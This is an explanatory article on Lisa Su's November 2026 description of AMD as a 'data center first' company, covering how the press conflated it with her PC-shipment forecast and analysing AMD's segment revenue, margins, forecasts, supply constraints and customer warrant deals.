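# Lisa Su's description of AMD as a "data center first" company

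## What Lisa Su said and where she said it

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is an American company that designs chips for PCs, game consoles and data centers, which house the servers that run cloud services and AI models. On November 3, 2026, Lisa Su, its chair and chief executive, said on a call with financial analysts that AMD was planning for PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. On November 5, she told Brian Sozzi, executive editor of Yahoo Finance, that AMD was a "data center first" company.

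By the next day, TechRadar's *AMD CEO enrages gamers by saying it's now a 'data center first'* had combined Su's two remarks in a single headline and reported that PC gamers saw them as an abandonment. She had made the remarks two days apart, in different settings, and only the first was about PCs.

### AMD and its chips

AMD designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, to make them. A factory prints the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A later step, packaging, mounts the finished chips on a base called a substrate, sometimes with memory alongside. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reports that Su told analysts AMD was working with its partners to secure enough wafers, substrates, packaging and memory. When Su speaks of expanding supply, as she did in the interview, she means getting these other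 companies to provide more.

The products fall into a few types. A processor, or CPU, runs a computer's programs. It has relatively few cores, but each is powerful and can work quickly through a long, varied chain of instructions. A graphics chip, or GPU, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits drawing images, where millions of pixels need similar calculations. An AI accelerator uses the same parallel design to train or run AI models. That work consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, so the accelerator has circuits for it and a lot of very fast memory.

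AMD's accelerators grew out of its graphics chips, and the industry still calls them GPUs. CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*, for instance, uses the term "data center GPUs". A report of booming GPU sales at AMD may therefore not be about the graphics cards that gamers buy.

AMD also designs semi-custom chips, each for one customer's device. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) lists devices that contain them, including Sony's PlayStation 5, Microsoft's Xbox Series X and S, and handheld PCs such as Valve's Steam Deck.

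| Name | What it is | Where it goes | AMD segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen | Processor | Desktop and laptop PCs | Client and Gaming |
| Radeon | Graphics chip | Graphics cards for PCs | Client and Gaming |
| Semi-custom chips | Processor and graphics in one design | Game consoles, some handheld PCs | Client and Gaming |
| EPYC | Processor for servers | Data centers | Data Center |
| Instinct | AI accelerator | Data centers | Data Center |
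| Helios | Rack-scale system with Instinct and EPYC chips | Data centers | Data Center |
| Versal | Chip that customers can reconfigure | Test equipment, communications, aerospace | Embedded |

A segment is a part of a company with separately reported revenue and profit. In its 2025 results, AMD counts EPYC and Instinct under Data Center and Ryzen under the client half of Client and Gaming. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* lists Embedded as the third segment. Embedded's products include the Versal line, to which AMD (2026) added a new model in the second quarter. The name "Data Center" can mislead, since the segment covers chips AMD sells for data centers that its customers run.

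AMD's Data Center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Client and Gaming revenue was $3.7 billion, according to Blackwood (2026), *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. That leaves about $1.1 billion for Embedded.

Many gamers knew AMD long before its server business mattered. *AMDs Chefin Lisa Su* (Zouhoum, 2026) describes the years when the company's reputation rested on inexpensive processors for gamers, the Athlon and Phenom lines. Ryzen took AMD into the upper tier of desktop processors from 2017, and its EPYC server processors went on sale the same year.

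### The earnings call of November 3

Publicly traded companies usually hold an earnings call after each quarter. Executives read prepared remarks about the results, then take questions from analysts at banks and research firms. AMD streams the audio of its calls live, so anyone can listen, but investors are the main audience.

According to TechSpot, Su reported record revenue and expected it to rise by more than 80% in 2027, with data centers contributing the most. She spoke more briefly and less optimistically about PCs. As Kovar quotes her, PC sell-through (sales to final buyers) had slowed late in the quarter because memory and other components cost more. AMD was holding its sell-in (its own sales to PC makers and distributors) to the same pace so that unsold stock would not pile up. She said AMD was "planning for PC market unit shipments to decline by a double-digit percentage" in 2027,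 the remark that made the news.

Su's wording is narrower than many of the retellings. "Unit shipments" means the number of machines, so she didn't say what would happen to prices or revenue. She was talking about the whole PC market, including the many PCs with chips from Intel and others. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% upward, and Su gave no figure. In the next sentence, she said that AMD expected to do better than the market because of upcoming Ryzen products and more sales to businesses.

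In the question period, an analyst returned to AMD's lower expectations for its client business. Su replied that the PC market remained important to the company. She said higher component prices were raising system prices, which would affect consumers more than other buyers. She then repeated the figure as AMD's "planning assumption for 2027". A company builds its production and budget around a planning assumption, which need not be the outcome it thinks most likely. TechSpot quotes another version from the same call, in which AMD was planning "for a down year for 2027".

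TechRadar made Su's remark sound stronger than it was when it wrote that she "predicts" that PC sales will "plummet". She did expect a fall, and by any ordinary reading a substantial one. But both times she brought it up on the call, she said "planning", and she tied this to keeping inventories healthy.

### The interview of November 5

Su spoke to Yahoo Finance on November 5. *AMD's Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being "Short-Sighted" About AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that AMD's shares fell 17% that day to close at $404.40, while an index of semiconductor companies fell 12%. Press coverage blamed fears of AI regulation and of a slowdown in data center building after the Democrats won Congress. "The market can be short-sighted, but it is what it is," Su said in a clip that Yahoo Finance posted that day, apparently from the same conversation with Sozzi. She added that she did not expect demand for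 AI chips to slow soon.

DoNews' *苏姿丰：AMD 是一家数据中心优先的公司*, a Chinese report that dates the interview to November 5, summarizes what Su said about AI demand and AMD's capacity to meet it. She argued that AI was spreading faster than many companies had expected. Firms that used to set their investment plans once a year were revising their budgets more often because they needed more computing power. She said AMD was responding by raising supply and working with customers on larger installations.

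*AMD si definisce un'azienda "data center first"* (Tagliaferri, 2026) gives a fuller account in Italian. As an example of the speed of adoption, Su cited Muse, Meta's AI agent, which she said had passed 10 million activations in 45 days. She then said AMD's data center business should grow by 50% between the third and fourth quarters of 2026 and more than double during 2027. These targets closely match the guidance AMD had given investors on November 3, which Ehsan sets out.

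At this point in Tagliaferri's account, Su says that AMD is a "data center first" company, that this is its profile, and that people need more computing power to run all these applications. Headlines rarely included her remark about computing power, which is the immediate context for the phrase.

Neither Tagliaferri nor DoNews prints the question Sozzi asked just before the remark, but it was most likely about how fast the data center business could grow. In Tagliaferri's article, the remark follows the growth targets, and the next question is whether AMD might raise its forecasts even further. Su saw ample room for acceleration but said the results would have to confirm it quarter by quarter. She then addressed Wall Street's worries about how much the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, are spending. The order of the article is decent but not conclusive evidence, because a journalist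 can rearrange an interview when writing it up.

TechRadar also quotes two fragments in Su's own English. She said that AMD had the resources to expand its supply and the "ability to help our customers", and that she saw AI becoming "more and more essential to every aspect of our lives". TechRadar's own interpretation, which fits the rest of the conversation, was that these customers were, sadly, data centers and not consumers.

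### How "now" got into the remark

The press covered the PC remark before Su's interview with Sozzi. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *AMD signe un trimestre record, mais s'attend à une année 2027 difficile* (2026) reported on November 4 that AMD expected a hard 2027 for the PC, and TechSpot covered the same point that day. The phrase "data center first" followed on November 6 and gave the technology press a slogan to use with the figure.

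Many of the new headlines also contained a word that Su does not seem to have used. "AMD is a data center first company" describes a state of affairs, and one that might be years old. "AMD is *now* a data center first company" announces a change, and to a gamer the change sounds like a demotion. The evidence that "now" came from the headline writers is fairly strong:

- TechRadar has "now" in its headline but places it outside the quotation marks, and its summary of the article leaves the word out.
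- Tagliaferri quotes the whole sentence in Italian, with no equivalent of "now".
- Zouhoum has "jetzt" (now) in the German headline, yet quotes the sentence in English as "We are a data center-first company."
- The link to Yahoo Finance's own video contains a title to the effect that AMD is a data center first company, says Lisa Su. It too lacks the word.

Only *Vous en doutiez ?* (Nerces, 2026), which is in French, puts "désormais" ("from now on" or "by now") inside the quotation marks. But it also replaces Su's "we" with "AMD", so it is a loose translation of her words and poor evidence against the other versions.

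Some reports also misstated the setting. Zouhoum, writing on November 7, says that Su spoke at a public event and that the quotation comes from an official company announcement. Both claims are wrong, and the article's only listed source is a report by the magazine PC Gamer. AMD did issue an official statement from Su with its results on November 3. The statement, which Blackwood reproduces, mentions a record quarter, nearly doubled Data Center sales and strengthening demand for Instinct and EPYC, but does not contain the phrase "data center first". On November 8, Nerces likewise has AMD "officially" affirming that consumers and gaming had slipped to second place, which goes well beyond the quoted sentence.

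*AMD's CEO called it a "data center first company"* (Hunt, 2026) correctly attributed the phrase to the Yahoo Finance interview on November 6 and asked whether people were misconstruing it.

The looser version still prevailed. A week later, AMD's Radeon account published a nostalgic post for gamers, and journalists cited Su's remark as background. TechSpot's *AMD wants gamers to remember Radeon loyalty* (2026) dated the post to "days after declaring itself a data center-first company", which makes Su's remark sound like a company declaration. In *AMD invita i giocatori a restare fedeli a Radeon*, Tagliaferri (2026) used the word "ormai", Italian for "by now", when summarizing Su's statement. The quotation in Tagliaferri's first report, eight days earlier, did not include that word.

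## What makes AMD a "data center first" company

A business can come first at a company in at least three ways. It can bring in more revenue and profit than any other part, add more new revenue than the others, or get priority for wafers, memory, engineers or money when they are scarce. The same business may not be first in all three ways, since a large one may have stopped growing, and a small one may get the company's best engineers for years before it earns much.

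Size is the easiest to check, because one quarter's accounts are enough if the company splits them by segment. Checking growth requires comparing accounts from two periods. Priority requires a different kind of evidence, because it shows only when two parts of the company need the same scarce resource and someone has to choose. An outsider would need to know, for instance, that AMD had enough wafers for server or PC processors, but not both, and chose servers. AMD's accounts wouldn't show that choice, because they cover the chips it sold and not the ones it could have made instead.

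Gamers who thought Su's remark meant AMD was abandoning them took it as a statement about which customers come first. Hunt similarly asked where AMD's resources would go next. But in another headline on the same article, Su was "just telling investors where the money is", which is about the size of the business.

### The third quarter of 2026 by segment

AMD's revenue for the quarter was $13.377 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. The table uses Blackwood's figures for Data Center, client and gaming. The Embedded figure is the rest of the revenue.

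| Business | Revenue | Share of AMD's revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | $8.546 billion | 63.9% | +97% |
| Client | about $2.949 billion | 22.0% | +7% |
| Gaming | $773 million | 5.8% | −40% |
| Embedded | about $1.109 billion | 8.3% | +29% |
| All of AMD | $13.377 billion | 100% | +45% |

TechSpot wrongly reported that AMD's total revenue grew by 97%, which was the growth of Data Center revenue alone. If total revenue had grown that much, it would have been about $6.8 billion a year earlier, but AMD (2025) reported $9.2 billion for that quarter.

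The gaming line understates how much of AMD's revenue comes from gamers, because AMD counts Ryzen processors as client revenue even when the buyer is building a gaming PC. Gamers account for more than 5.8% of AMD's revenue, but how much more is unclear because AMD's earnings releases don't split client revenue between gamers and other buyers.

The gap in profit is wider than the gap in revenue. Data Center made an operating profit of $2.882 billion and Client and Gaming made $573 million, so Data Center earned five times the profit on 2.3 times the revenue. Dividing profit by revenue gives the operating margin:

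- Data Center: 2.882 ÷ 8.546 = 34%
- Client and Gaming: 0.573 ÷ 3.722 = 15%

AMD kept about 34 cents of each dollar of Data Center sales and 15 cents of each dollar of Client and Gaming sales. Both margins would be lower if the segments carried all of the company's costs. AMD reports some expenses separately under "All other", chiefly employees' stock awards and the gradual write-down of assets from acquisitions. In the second quarter of 2026, according to AMD, these came to $1.081 billion. Comparing the segments is still useful, but it can't show whether Radeon cards make money on their own, because AMD publishes a single profit figure for client and gaming together.

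A year earlier, the two segments were much closer in revenue and margin. In the third quarter of 2025, Client and Gaming had revenue of $4.048 billion and a margin of 21%, compared with $4.341 billion and 25% for Data Center. Client and Gaming's revenue has since fallen by 8% and its profit by 34%, while Data Center's profit has grown to 2.7 times what it was.

In the second quarter of 2025, Data Center had revenue of $3.240 billion, less than the $3.621 billion for Client and Gaming, and it lost $155 million. AMD took an $800 million charge that quarter, largely for stock it could no longer sell as planned after the US government restricted exports of its MI308 accelerator. Without the charge, Data Center would have made about $645 million, still less than the $767 million that Client and Gaming earned.

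### Where AMD's growth came from

Data Center's share of AMD's revenue rose from 47% in the third quarter of 2025 to 58% in the second quarter of 2026 and 64% in the third. The table shows this share alongside Data Center's share of AMD's growth, which is the segment's year-over-year revenue increase divided by the increase for the whole company.

| Quarter | Data Center share of revenue | Data Center share of growth | Data Center margin | Client and Gaming margin |
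|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 47% | 33% | 25% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 52% | 58% | 33% | 18% |
| Q1 2026 | 56% | 75% | 28% | 16% |
| Q2 2026 | 58% | 90% | 31% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 64% | 102% | 34% | 15% |

Data Center accounted for 102% of AMD's growth over the year because it added $4.205 billion while AMD as a whole added $4.131 billion, meaning everything else together shrank slightly. The 33% margin at the end of 2025 was raised by AMD's reversal of about $360 million of its earlier charges on the MI308 in that quarter.

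Through most of 2025, AMD's growth came mainly from PCs and consoles. AMD reported that revenue rose by $8.9 billion for the full year, with Client and Gaming adding $4.9 billion and Data Center $4.1 billion, while Embedded declined slightly. Client and Gaming's operating profit rose by almost $1.7 billion, and Data Center's by about $0.1 billion. The export charges, which cost AMD a net $440 million over the year, account for some of that difference but not most of it.

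Data Center's share of annual revenue fell from 49% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, even though the segment grew by 32%, because Client and Gaming grew by 51%. A company can put enormous effort into data centers and still see their share of revenue fall if PC sales grow faster.

The change came in the last quarter of 2025 and was clear by the spring. When AMD (2026) published its first-quarter results in May, Su called Data Center "now the primary driver of our revenue and earnings growth". The figures support her claim. Data Center had supplied three quarters of the growth in revenue over the previous year, and its operating profit had risen by $667 million, compared with $79 million for Client and Gaming.

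Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue outside Data Center fell only slightly, from $4.905 billion to $4.831 billion. If it had stayed level, Data Center's share would still have reached 63.5%, only 0.4 percentage points below the actual figure. Almost all of the rise in share therefore came from higher Data Center sales. Gains in client and Embedded revenue nearly offset the steep fall in gaming.

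### What a share above 80% would leave for everything else

On the November 3 call, an analyst asked Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, about the company's revenue mix. TechSpot quotes her as expecting Data Center to be "more than 80% of total company revenue" in 2027. On the same call, Su forecast that total revenue would grow by more than 80% that year, which helps readers check whether AMD's other businesses would shrink, as a PC gamer might assume.

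AMD's revenue was $10.253 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.536 billion in the second and $13.377 billion in the third. Its guidance for the fourth is about $17 billion, which brings the year to roughly $52.2 billion. What remains for the other businesses in 2027 is then:

other revenue = 2026 revenue × (1 + growth) × (1 − Data Center share)

If growth and Data Center's share of revenue were both exactly 80%, total revenue in 2027 would be $93.9 billion, with $75.1 billion from Data Center and $18.8 billion from client, gaming and Embedded combined.

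AMD's other segments brought in $14.1 billion over the first three quarters of 2026. Su's target of 50% growth over the third quarter would put Data Center revenue at about $12.8 billion in the fourth. That would leave $4.2 billion of the $17 billion for the other segments, bringing their estimated revenue for the year to $18.3 billion. So at exactly 80% and 80%, their revenue would go up by 3%, and they would not have to shrink for Data Center's share to rise.

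The $4.2 billion is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large rounded numbers. If the other businesses instead repeat their third quarter, they will end 2026 with about $19 billion and, by the same calculation, fall by 1% in 2027. In both cases they stay about level while Data Center more than doubles.

But Hu and Su both said "more than", so either figure could be higher. Faster total growth would leave more revenue for the other businesses, while a higher Data Center share would leave less. The table shows the other businesses' 2027 revenue for several combinations, with the change from $18.3 billion in brackets.

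| Data Center share in 2027 | Total growth of 80% | Total growth of 90% | Total growth of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $18.8 billion (+3%) | $19.8 billion (+8%) | $20.9 billion (+14%) |
| 82% | $16.9 billion (−8%) | $17.8 billion (−3%) | $18.8 billion (+3%) |
| 85% | $14.1 billion (−23%) | $14.9 billion (−19%) | $15.6 billion (−15%) |

The result for AMD's other businesses depends much more on Data Center's share of revenue than on total revenue growth. If total revenue grows by 80%, the other businesses begin to shrink once Data Center passes 80.5% of the total. If total revenue doubles, that threshold rises only to 82.5%. At a share of 85%, they would shrink seriously in every column. Hu would probably have said "about 85%" if she had expected that, so the top row is the most likely, but this is a guess about how finance chiefs talk.

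The implications for PC buyers depend partly on Embedded. If Embedded's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third, its 2026 total will be about $4.1 billion, leaving some $14.2 billion for Client and Gaming. If Embedded then grows by 20% in 2027, slower than its latest pace, it would account for $4.9 billion of the $18.8 billion. Client and Gaming would make up the other $13.9 billion, a decline of around 2%. Hu's statement is therefore compatible with a flat or slightly smaller PC and console business, as well as a much smaller one.

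The two forecasts also fit what Su has said about Data Center. Newsquawk's *AMD (AMD) CEO says now expect data centre segment revenue* reported as early as August 2026 that she expected the segment's revenue to more than double in 2027. In the example, the segment grows to 2.2 times its 2026 revenue. If it only doubled and the other businesses' revenue stayed flat, AMD's total would grow by 65% and Data Center would make up 79% of it, short of both forecasts.

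### How long AMD has been saying this

Su had called AMD a "data center first" company at least two years before the Yahoo Finance interview. At a Goldman Sachs investor conference on September 9, 2024, the interviewer asked her about AMD's position in server processors, where its market share had once been in the low single digits (transcript: AMD, *Goldman Sachs Technology Communacopia and Technology Conference*, 2024). Su replied that data centers had made up a similarly small percentage of AMD's revenue then, and continued: "In our last quarter, I think data center was over 50% of our revenue ..."

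In 2024, Su called AMD "data center first" because of the size of its data center business. She was a little imprecise about that business's share of the company, or at least cautious enough to add "I think". AMD's accounts put Data Center at 46% of revenue for the first half of 2024 and 52% for the third quarter, which had about three weeks left when she spoke. She and the interviewer were discussing sales of EPYC processors to cloud companies and other large businesses, and neither suggested that PCs would pay for the data center business.

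Su may not have meant exactly the same thing in the November 2026 interview, where she tied the phrase to people's need for computing power, which sounds more like growth than size. But she had already used nearly the same sentence in public to describe the company's accounts, which is good evidence against reading the later remark as an announcement.

The ambition behind the "data center first" description goes back to at least May 2015, when Su called data centers "probably the single biggest bet we are making as a company" at her first analyst day as chief executive. Fortune (2015) reported that the data center business was bringing in less than $300 million a year, compared with $3 billion for AMD's larger chip business. It also reported that AMD was already pursuing data centers to make up for weak PC sales.

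At that point data centers were neither AMD's largest business nor its fastest-growing. A "bet" is a decision about where to put money and engineers, so if any of the three meanings of "first" applied to AMD in 2015, it was first in line for those resources. At a UBS conference in December 2024, Forrest Norrod, head of AMD's data center group, recalled joining the company almost exactly ten years earlier and spending the decade building up its range of data center products, starting with server processors because AMD already had some history there (AMD, 2024).

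AI became Su's top priority later. At the Goldman Sachs event in 2024, the interviewer reminded her that a year earlier she had listed AMD's priorities as something like AI number one, AI number two and AI number three. "I might have said that," Su answered. She said AI was still "a huge priority", but that she meant AI from end to end, with the data center as one very important part. That would include PCs that run AI models themselves, which she discussed later in the conversation.

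AMD devoted a large part of its November 2025 Financial Analyst Day to data centers. Its summary of the event, which has "Data Center Leadership" in its title, includes a plan for new accelerators every year and a target of the third quarter of 2026 for the Helios system (AMD, 2025). It also lists AMD's share of spending on server processors as about 40%. AMD set a company-wide growth target of 35% at the event, and Su said in August 2026 that she expected to beat it.

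AMD's plans also included PCs. In AMD's 2025 post *From Momentum to Market Leadership*, Jack Huynh, who runs the company's PC and graphics group, explained how AMD meant to speed up growth in client and gaming. At a UBS conference on December 3, 2025, the analyst Timothy Arcuri said he had been surprised at the Analyst Day by AMD's goal of winning more than 40% of the PC processor market. Su put the current share in the mid to high twenties.

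### Who is first in line

In AMD's transcript, *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference* (2025), Arcuri observed that AMD was competing with Intel in PCs and Nvidia in AI despite not being a very large company. He also asked the question that matters most to gamers, which was whether Su felt she had to "disinvest in certain areas and invest in others."

Su didn't answer yes or no. She said the breadth of the business was a strength, because AMD's engineers develop basic technology that goes into processors, graphics chips and other products. She added that "AI sits above all of this", which is close to a ranking, but then explained that AMD's AI work was meant to serve all its products.

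Earlier in the conversation, Su spoke more directly about where AMD's engineers went. She said the company had "pivoted" its research and development toward high-performance computing and AI, and that "data center is the place to be". This is the best evidence from Su herself that data centers get priority for at least one scarce resource. But a pivot may involve hiring new people instead of moving existing staff, and she named no PC product that AMD had delayed or dropped to make room for data center work.

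AMD's earnings release gives research and development spending and capital spending only for the company as a whole, so neither figure shows how much went to data centers. In the first half of 2026, AMD spent $4.9 billion on research and development, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, and its capital spending more than doubled to $1.2 billion. Even a split by segment would be hard to interpret, because much of the design work serves more than one business. For example, AMD uses the Zen 5 processor design in both the Turin generation of EPYC server chips and the Ryzen 7 9850X3D, which it advertises as the fastest gaming processor.

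AMD's margins give it a reason to favor Data Center over Client and Gaming. In the third quarter of 2026, Data Center earned on average more than twice as much profit per dollar of sales. A year earlier, the two margins were only about three percentage points apart, so the incentive has grown a lot. But these margins are averages over very different products, and the relevant figure in a shortage would be profit per wafer or per unit of memory, which AMD doesn't publish. Contracts with console makers or cloud companies could also commit AMD to supplying one customer even when another would pay more.

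In February 2026, Su told analysts that AMD had increased its capacity for server processors and expected to keep increasing it through the year, according to CRN Asia's *AMD CEO expects server CPU supply ramp to help boost revenue*. She gave this as one reason for a higher server forecast. Her statement is relevant evidence of AMD's priorities because it concerns supply itself rather than the resulting sales. It does not show whether AMD put servers ahead of PCs, however, because AMD may have ordered additional wafers from TSMC or used wafers that would otherwise have become Ryzen chips.

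## What data center customers are buying and whether demand will last

AMD's data center customers mainly buy EPYC server processors and Instinct accelerators. Kovar reports that in the third quarter of 2026, EPYC sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled from a year earlier, exceeding AMD's forecast of just over 80% growth. Instinct sales set a record. EPYC apparently still brought in more, but AMD's data center AI revenue should overtake its server processor revenue in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report with a translation of the earnings call.

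### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

When a chatbot answers a simple question, nearly all the computing goes into running the model on accelerators. An agent, which is an AI program that works through a task in many steps, also needs an ordinary processor for some of those steps.

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its website. The model writes a command to open a file, and a processor runs it and returns the result. The model then proposes a change, a processor runs the website's tests, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass. Processors also run the software that tracks the steps and divides work among several agents.

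In July 2026, Su said that agents need many GPUs for inference (running a trained model) and many CPUs to coordinate each step, according to Wallstreetcn's *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, writes less precisely that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. That is true of the commands and tests that agents run, but the model still needs an accelerator such as a GPU, so agents raise demand for both.

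Cloud companies added a lot of EPYC capacity for agents in the third quarter, and Su called agents "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". In Eastmoney's translation she credits them with significant growth but gives no figure, so it's hard to tell how much of the EPYC boom depends on them. Some of it clearly doesn't, because cloud companies also bought EPYC servers for their own internal services, and AMD won dozens of first-time customers in finance, retail, healthcare and communications.

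EPYC chips also go into head nodes, the servers that feed data to accelerators and manage their work. OpenAI chose Turin, the fifth EPYC generation, for the head nodes of the first accelerators it has designed itself. AMD can therefore earn money from AI systems that don't use Instinct.

Venice, the sixth generation, began shipping for revenue in the third quarter. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice designs, 20% more than for Turin. One version of AMD's Helion rack contains only processors, up to 144 of them. The largest Venice chip can run 512 threads, or streams of instructions, at once, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). A rack with 144 of these chips can therefore run 73,728 threads, which is useful for running many agents side by side.

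### What is in a Helios rack

Helios is a rack, or cabinet of connected servers, built around accelerators. Each rack holds 72 Instinct MI455X accelerators and 18 Venice processors. AMD's Pensando networking chips connect these chips to each other and to other racks.

AMD sells whole racks because the largest AI models are too big for one accelerator. Engineers split a model across many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. A slow connection leaves expensive accelerators idle, so the wiring, power supply and software matter almost as much as the chips. AMD estimates that its Helios rack produces up to 30% more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack. That figure comes from AMD's own tests and calculations on one model and uses projected rental prices, so it is weak evidence of what customers will get.

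Su said on November 3 that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running the first Helios racks. Anthropic and OpenAI develop AI models, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, and Meta uses AI throughout its own services. AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, as it had planned a year earlier. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are due to start shipping Helios systems in the fourth quarter.

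Customers use these racks for both training and inference. Wallstreetcn reports that Su expected inference to make up about 60% of the world's AI computing in 2026. This affects how long demand lasts, because a developer can postpone training its next model, but inference continues as long as people use the current one.

### The forecast for 2027

AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, 66% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected $16.2 billion, according to *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026). For 2027, Su forecast that total revenue would grow by more than 80%, with server revenue about doubling and data center AI revenue more than doubling.

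Three months earlier, AMD had expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027. According to Eastmoney's translation, Su said AMD raised the forecast because customers had expanded their plans for EPYC and Instinct and AMD had obtained more supply. The forecast therefore depends on what customers have told AMD they will install and what its suppliers have agreed to deliver.

AMD's current forecasts are far above the long-term target it set in November 2025, which was revenue growth of more than 35% a year. Revenue was about $34.6 billion in 2025, so growth of exactly 35% a year would bring it to $46.8 billion in 2026, $63.1 billion in 2027 and $85.2 billion in 2028. Under its current forecasts, AMD's revenue would be about $52 billion in 2026 and $94 billion in 2027, passing the 2028 figure a year early.

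AMD's recent forecasts have been cautious. In August it forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million, according to S&P Global (2026), and actual revenue was $13.377 billion. But the quarter was already under way by then, and a forecast for the whole of 2027 leaves customers much more time to change their minds.

### Supply limits and 3 gigawatts of new systems

On the call, Su said AMD needed to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory, all of which an accelerator requires. Advanced packaging places the accelerator's circuits beside stacks of HBM, a very fast memory, so that data travels only a short distance. If TSMC delivered 20% more wafers but memory makers delivered only 5% more HBM, AMD could finish only about 5% more accelerators of the same design. The memory shortage that affects PCs therefore limits AMD's data center business too.

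Wheatley reports that Su visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and said afterwards that AMD planned to increase its supply substantially in the coming year. Ehsan quotes her telling analysts that "demand is higher than supply". Both statements can be true if AMD has secured enough parts to meet its forecast but could sell more chips if it had more parts.

Excess demand gives AMD some protection, because if one customer cuts an order, another might take the chips. But orders can overstate demand, because buyers in a shortage sometimes order more than they need, hoping to get enough.

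AMD and its customers measure the largest orders in gigawatts, the electrical power the finished systems will draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027. She replied that AMD had planned the expansion with them and had a good view of the land, power and buildings available. "So we know where the GPUs are going," she said, down to the particular data centers.

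This is a good answer to the worry about duplicate orders, since a customer that has assigned chips to a building with a power supply probably wants them. In the remarks Kovar quotes, though, she didn't address the financing.

A rough calculation puts AMD's AI revenue in 2027 at around $11.5 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt. If AMD's total revenue grows by 80% that year and Data Center makes up 80% of it, the segment will bring in about $75 billion, up from about $34 billion in 2026. Servers probably account for between 50% and 60% of the 2026 figure. If server revenue doubles, it will reach $34 billion to $41 billion in 2027, leaving about $34 billion to $41 billion for AI, which is then divided by 3 gigawatts.

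If one gigawatt of chips slipped from 2027 into 2028 and no other customer took them, AMD's 2027 growth would drop from 80% to about 55%. AMD would still be growing fast, but a delay at perhaps one customer would have made it miss its forecast badly.

### A few large customers and AMD's payments to them

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic account for most of the gigawatts that AMD has announced. The first gigawatt for each would add up to the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027, though AMD may not calculate the figure that way. Microsoft and Oracle are also installing racks.

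| Customer | Planned purchases | Timing or commitment | What AMD has granted or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt from late 2026 into 2027 | Warrant for up to about 10% of AMD |
| Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt is a binding commitment | Warrant for up to 160 million shares, and a $1 billion investment |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt to start in the first half of 2027 | A $5 billion investment |

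The plans total up to 14 gigawatts, but Meta committed to only the first of its six gigawatts when it signed its agreement in February 2026, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026).

AMD has encouraged Meta to keep buying by giving it a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each until February 2031. Meta earns the shares in stages. The first stage requires AMD to ship the first gigawatt, and the whole warrant requires Meta to buy all six. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds, the last of them $600, and Meta has to meet some technical and commercial conditions.

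At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because issuing shares to Meta would shrink their stakes. AMD had 1.632 billion shares outstanding in July, so Meta's shares would add 9.8% to the total, and an investor who owned 1% of AMD would end up with about 0.91%.

The shares would be worth $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts, more than the revenue per gigawatt estimated above. The comparison is loose, because later systems may cost more and the shares will be worth that much only if investors come to value AMD very highly. Even so, the warrant amounts to a very large discount. This makes the orders weaker evidence that customers prefer AMD's accelerators, since a customer might also be buying them for the shares. But the warrant also gives Meta a strong reason to keep buying, which makes the demand less likely to disappear.

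A reporter asked Su in July why AMD had given OpenAI a warrant but had structured the Anthropic deal differently. Su answered that every deal was different, and that OpenAI had worked with AMD since an earlier accelerator, the MI300, and had made a very large commitment. She added that demand for the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, had exceeded AMD's original expectations. If demand is that strong, AMD may need to offer less to the next customer, but Su did not say whether OpenAI would have bought on ordinary terms.

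The warrants already affect AMD's reported profit. AMD carries customer warrants as a liability and revalues them each quarter. When its share price rises, the warrants normally become more valuable and AMD records a loss, although it pays no cash. Blackwood reports that the change came to $1.097 billion in the third quarter. AMD's operating profit rose 42% from the second quarter, but its net income rose only 6%. AMD leaves the warrant charge out of its adjusted profit, which is reasonable for judging how well the chips sell but less so for judging what shareholders keep.

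The investments raise a similar problem because AMD helps finance some of the demand for its chips by putting money into companies that then buy them. For Meta, $1 billion is small compared with the cost of even one gigawatt. Anthropic's $5 billion could be about a fifth of what AMD would receive for 2 gigawatts, by the same rough estimate, though Anthropic doesn't have to spend the money on AMD's products. If outside investors became less willing to fund AI companies, AMD could lose sales while its stakes in those companies lost value.

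Businesses further down the chain might also spend less. By July some companies had begun to limit their budgets for tokens, and a reporter asked Su why she still expected rapid growth. She conceded that forecasting a market was among the hardest things to do, but argued that people use AI more as it becomes more useful, and that companies had moved from using it to cut costs to using it to develop products. She also pointed out that large customers have to plan years ahead for chips, power and buildings. Those plans are probably better evidence of demand in 2027 than her argument about usefulness, but customers can still cut them back.

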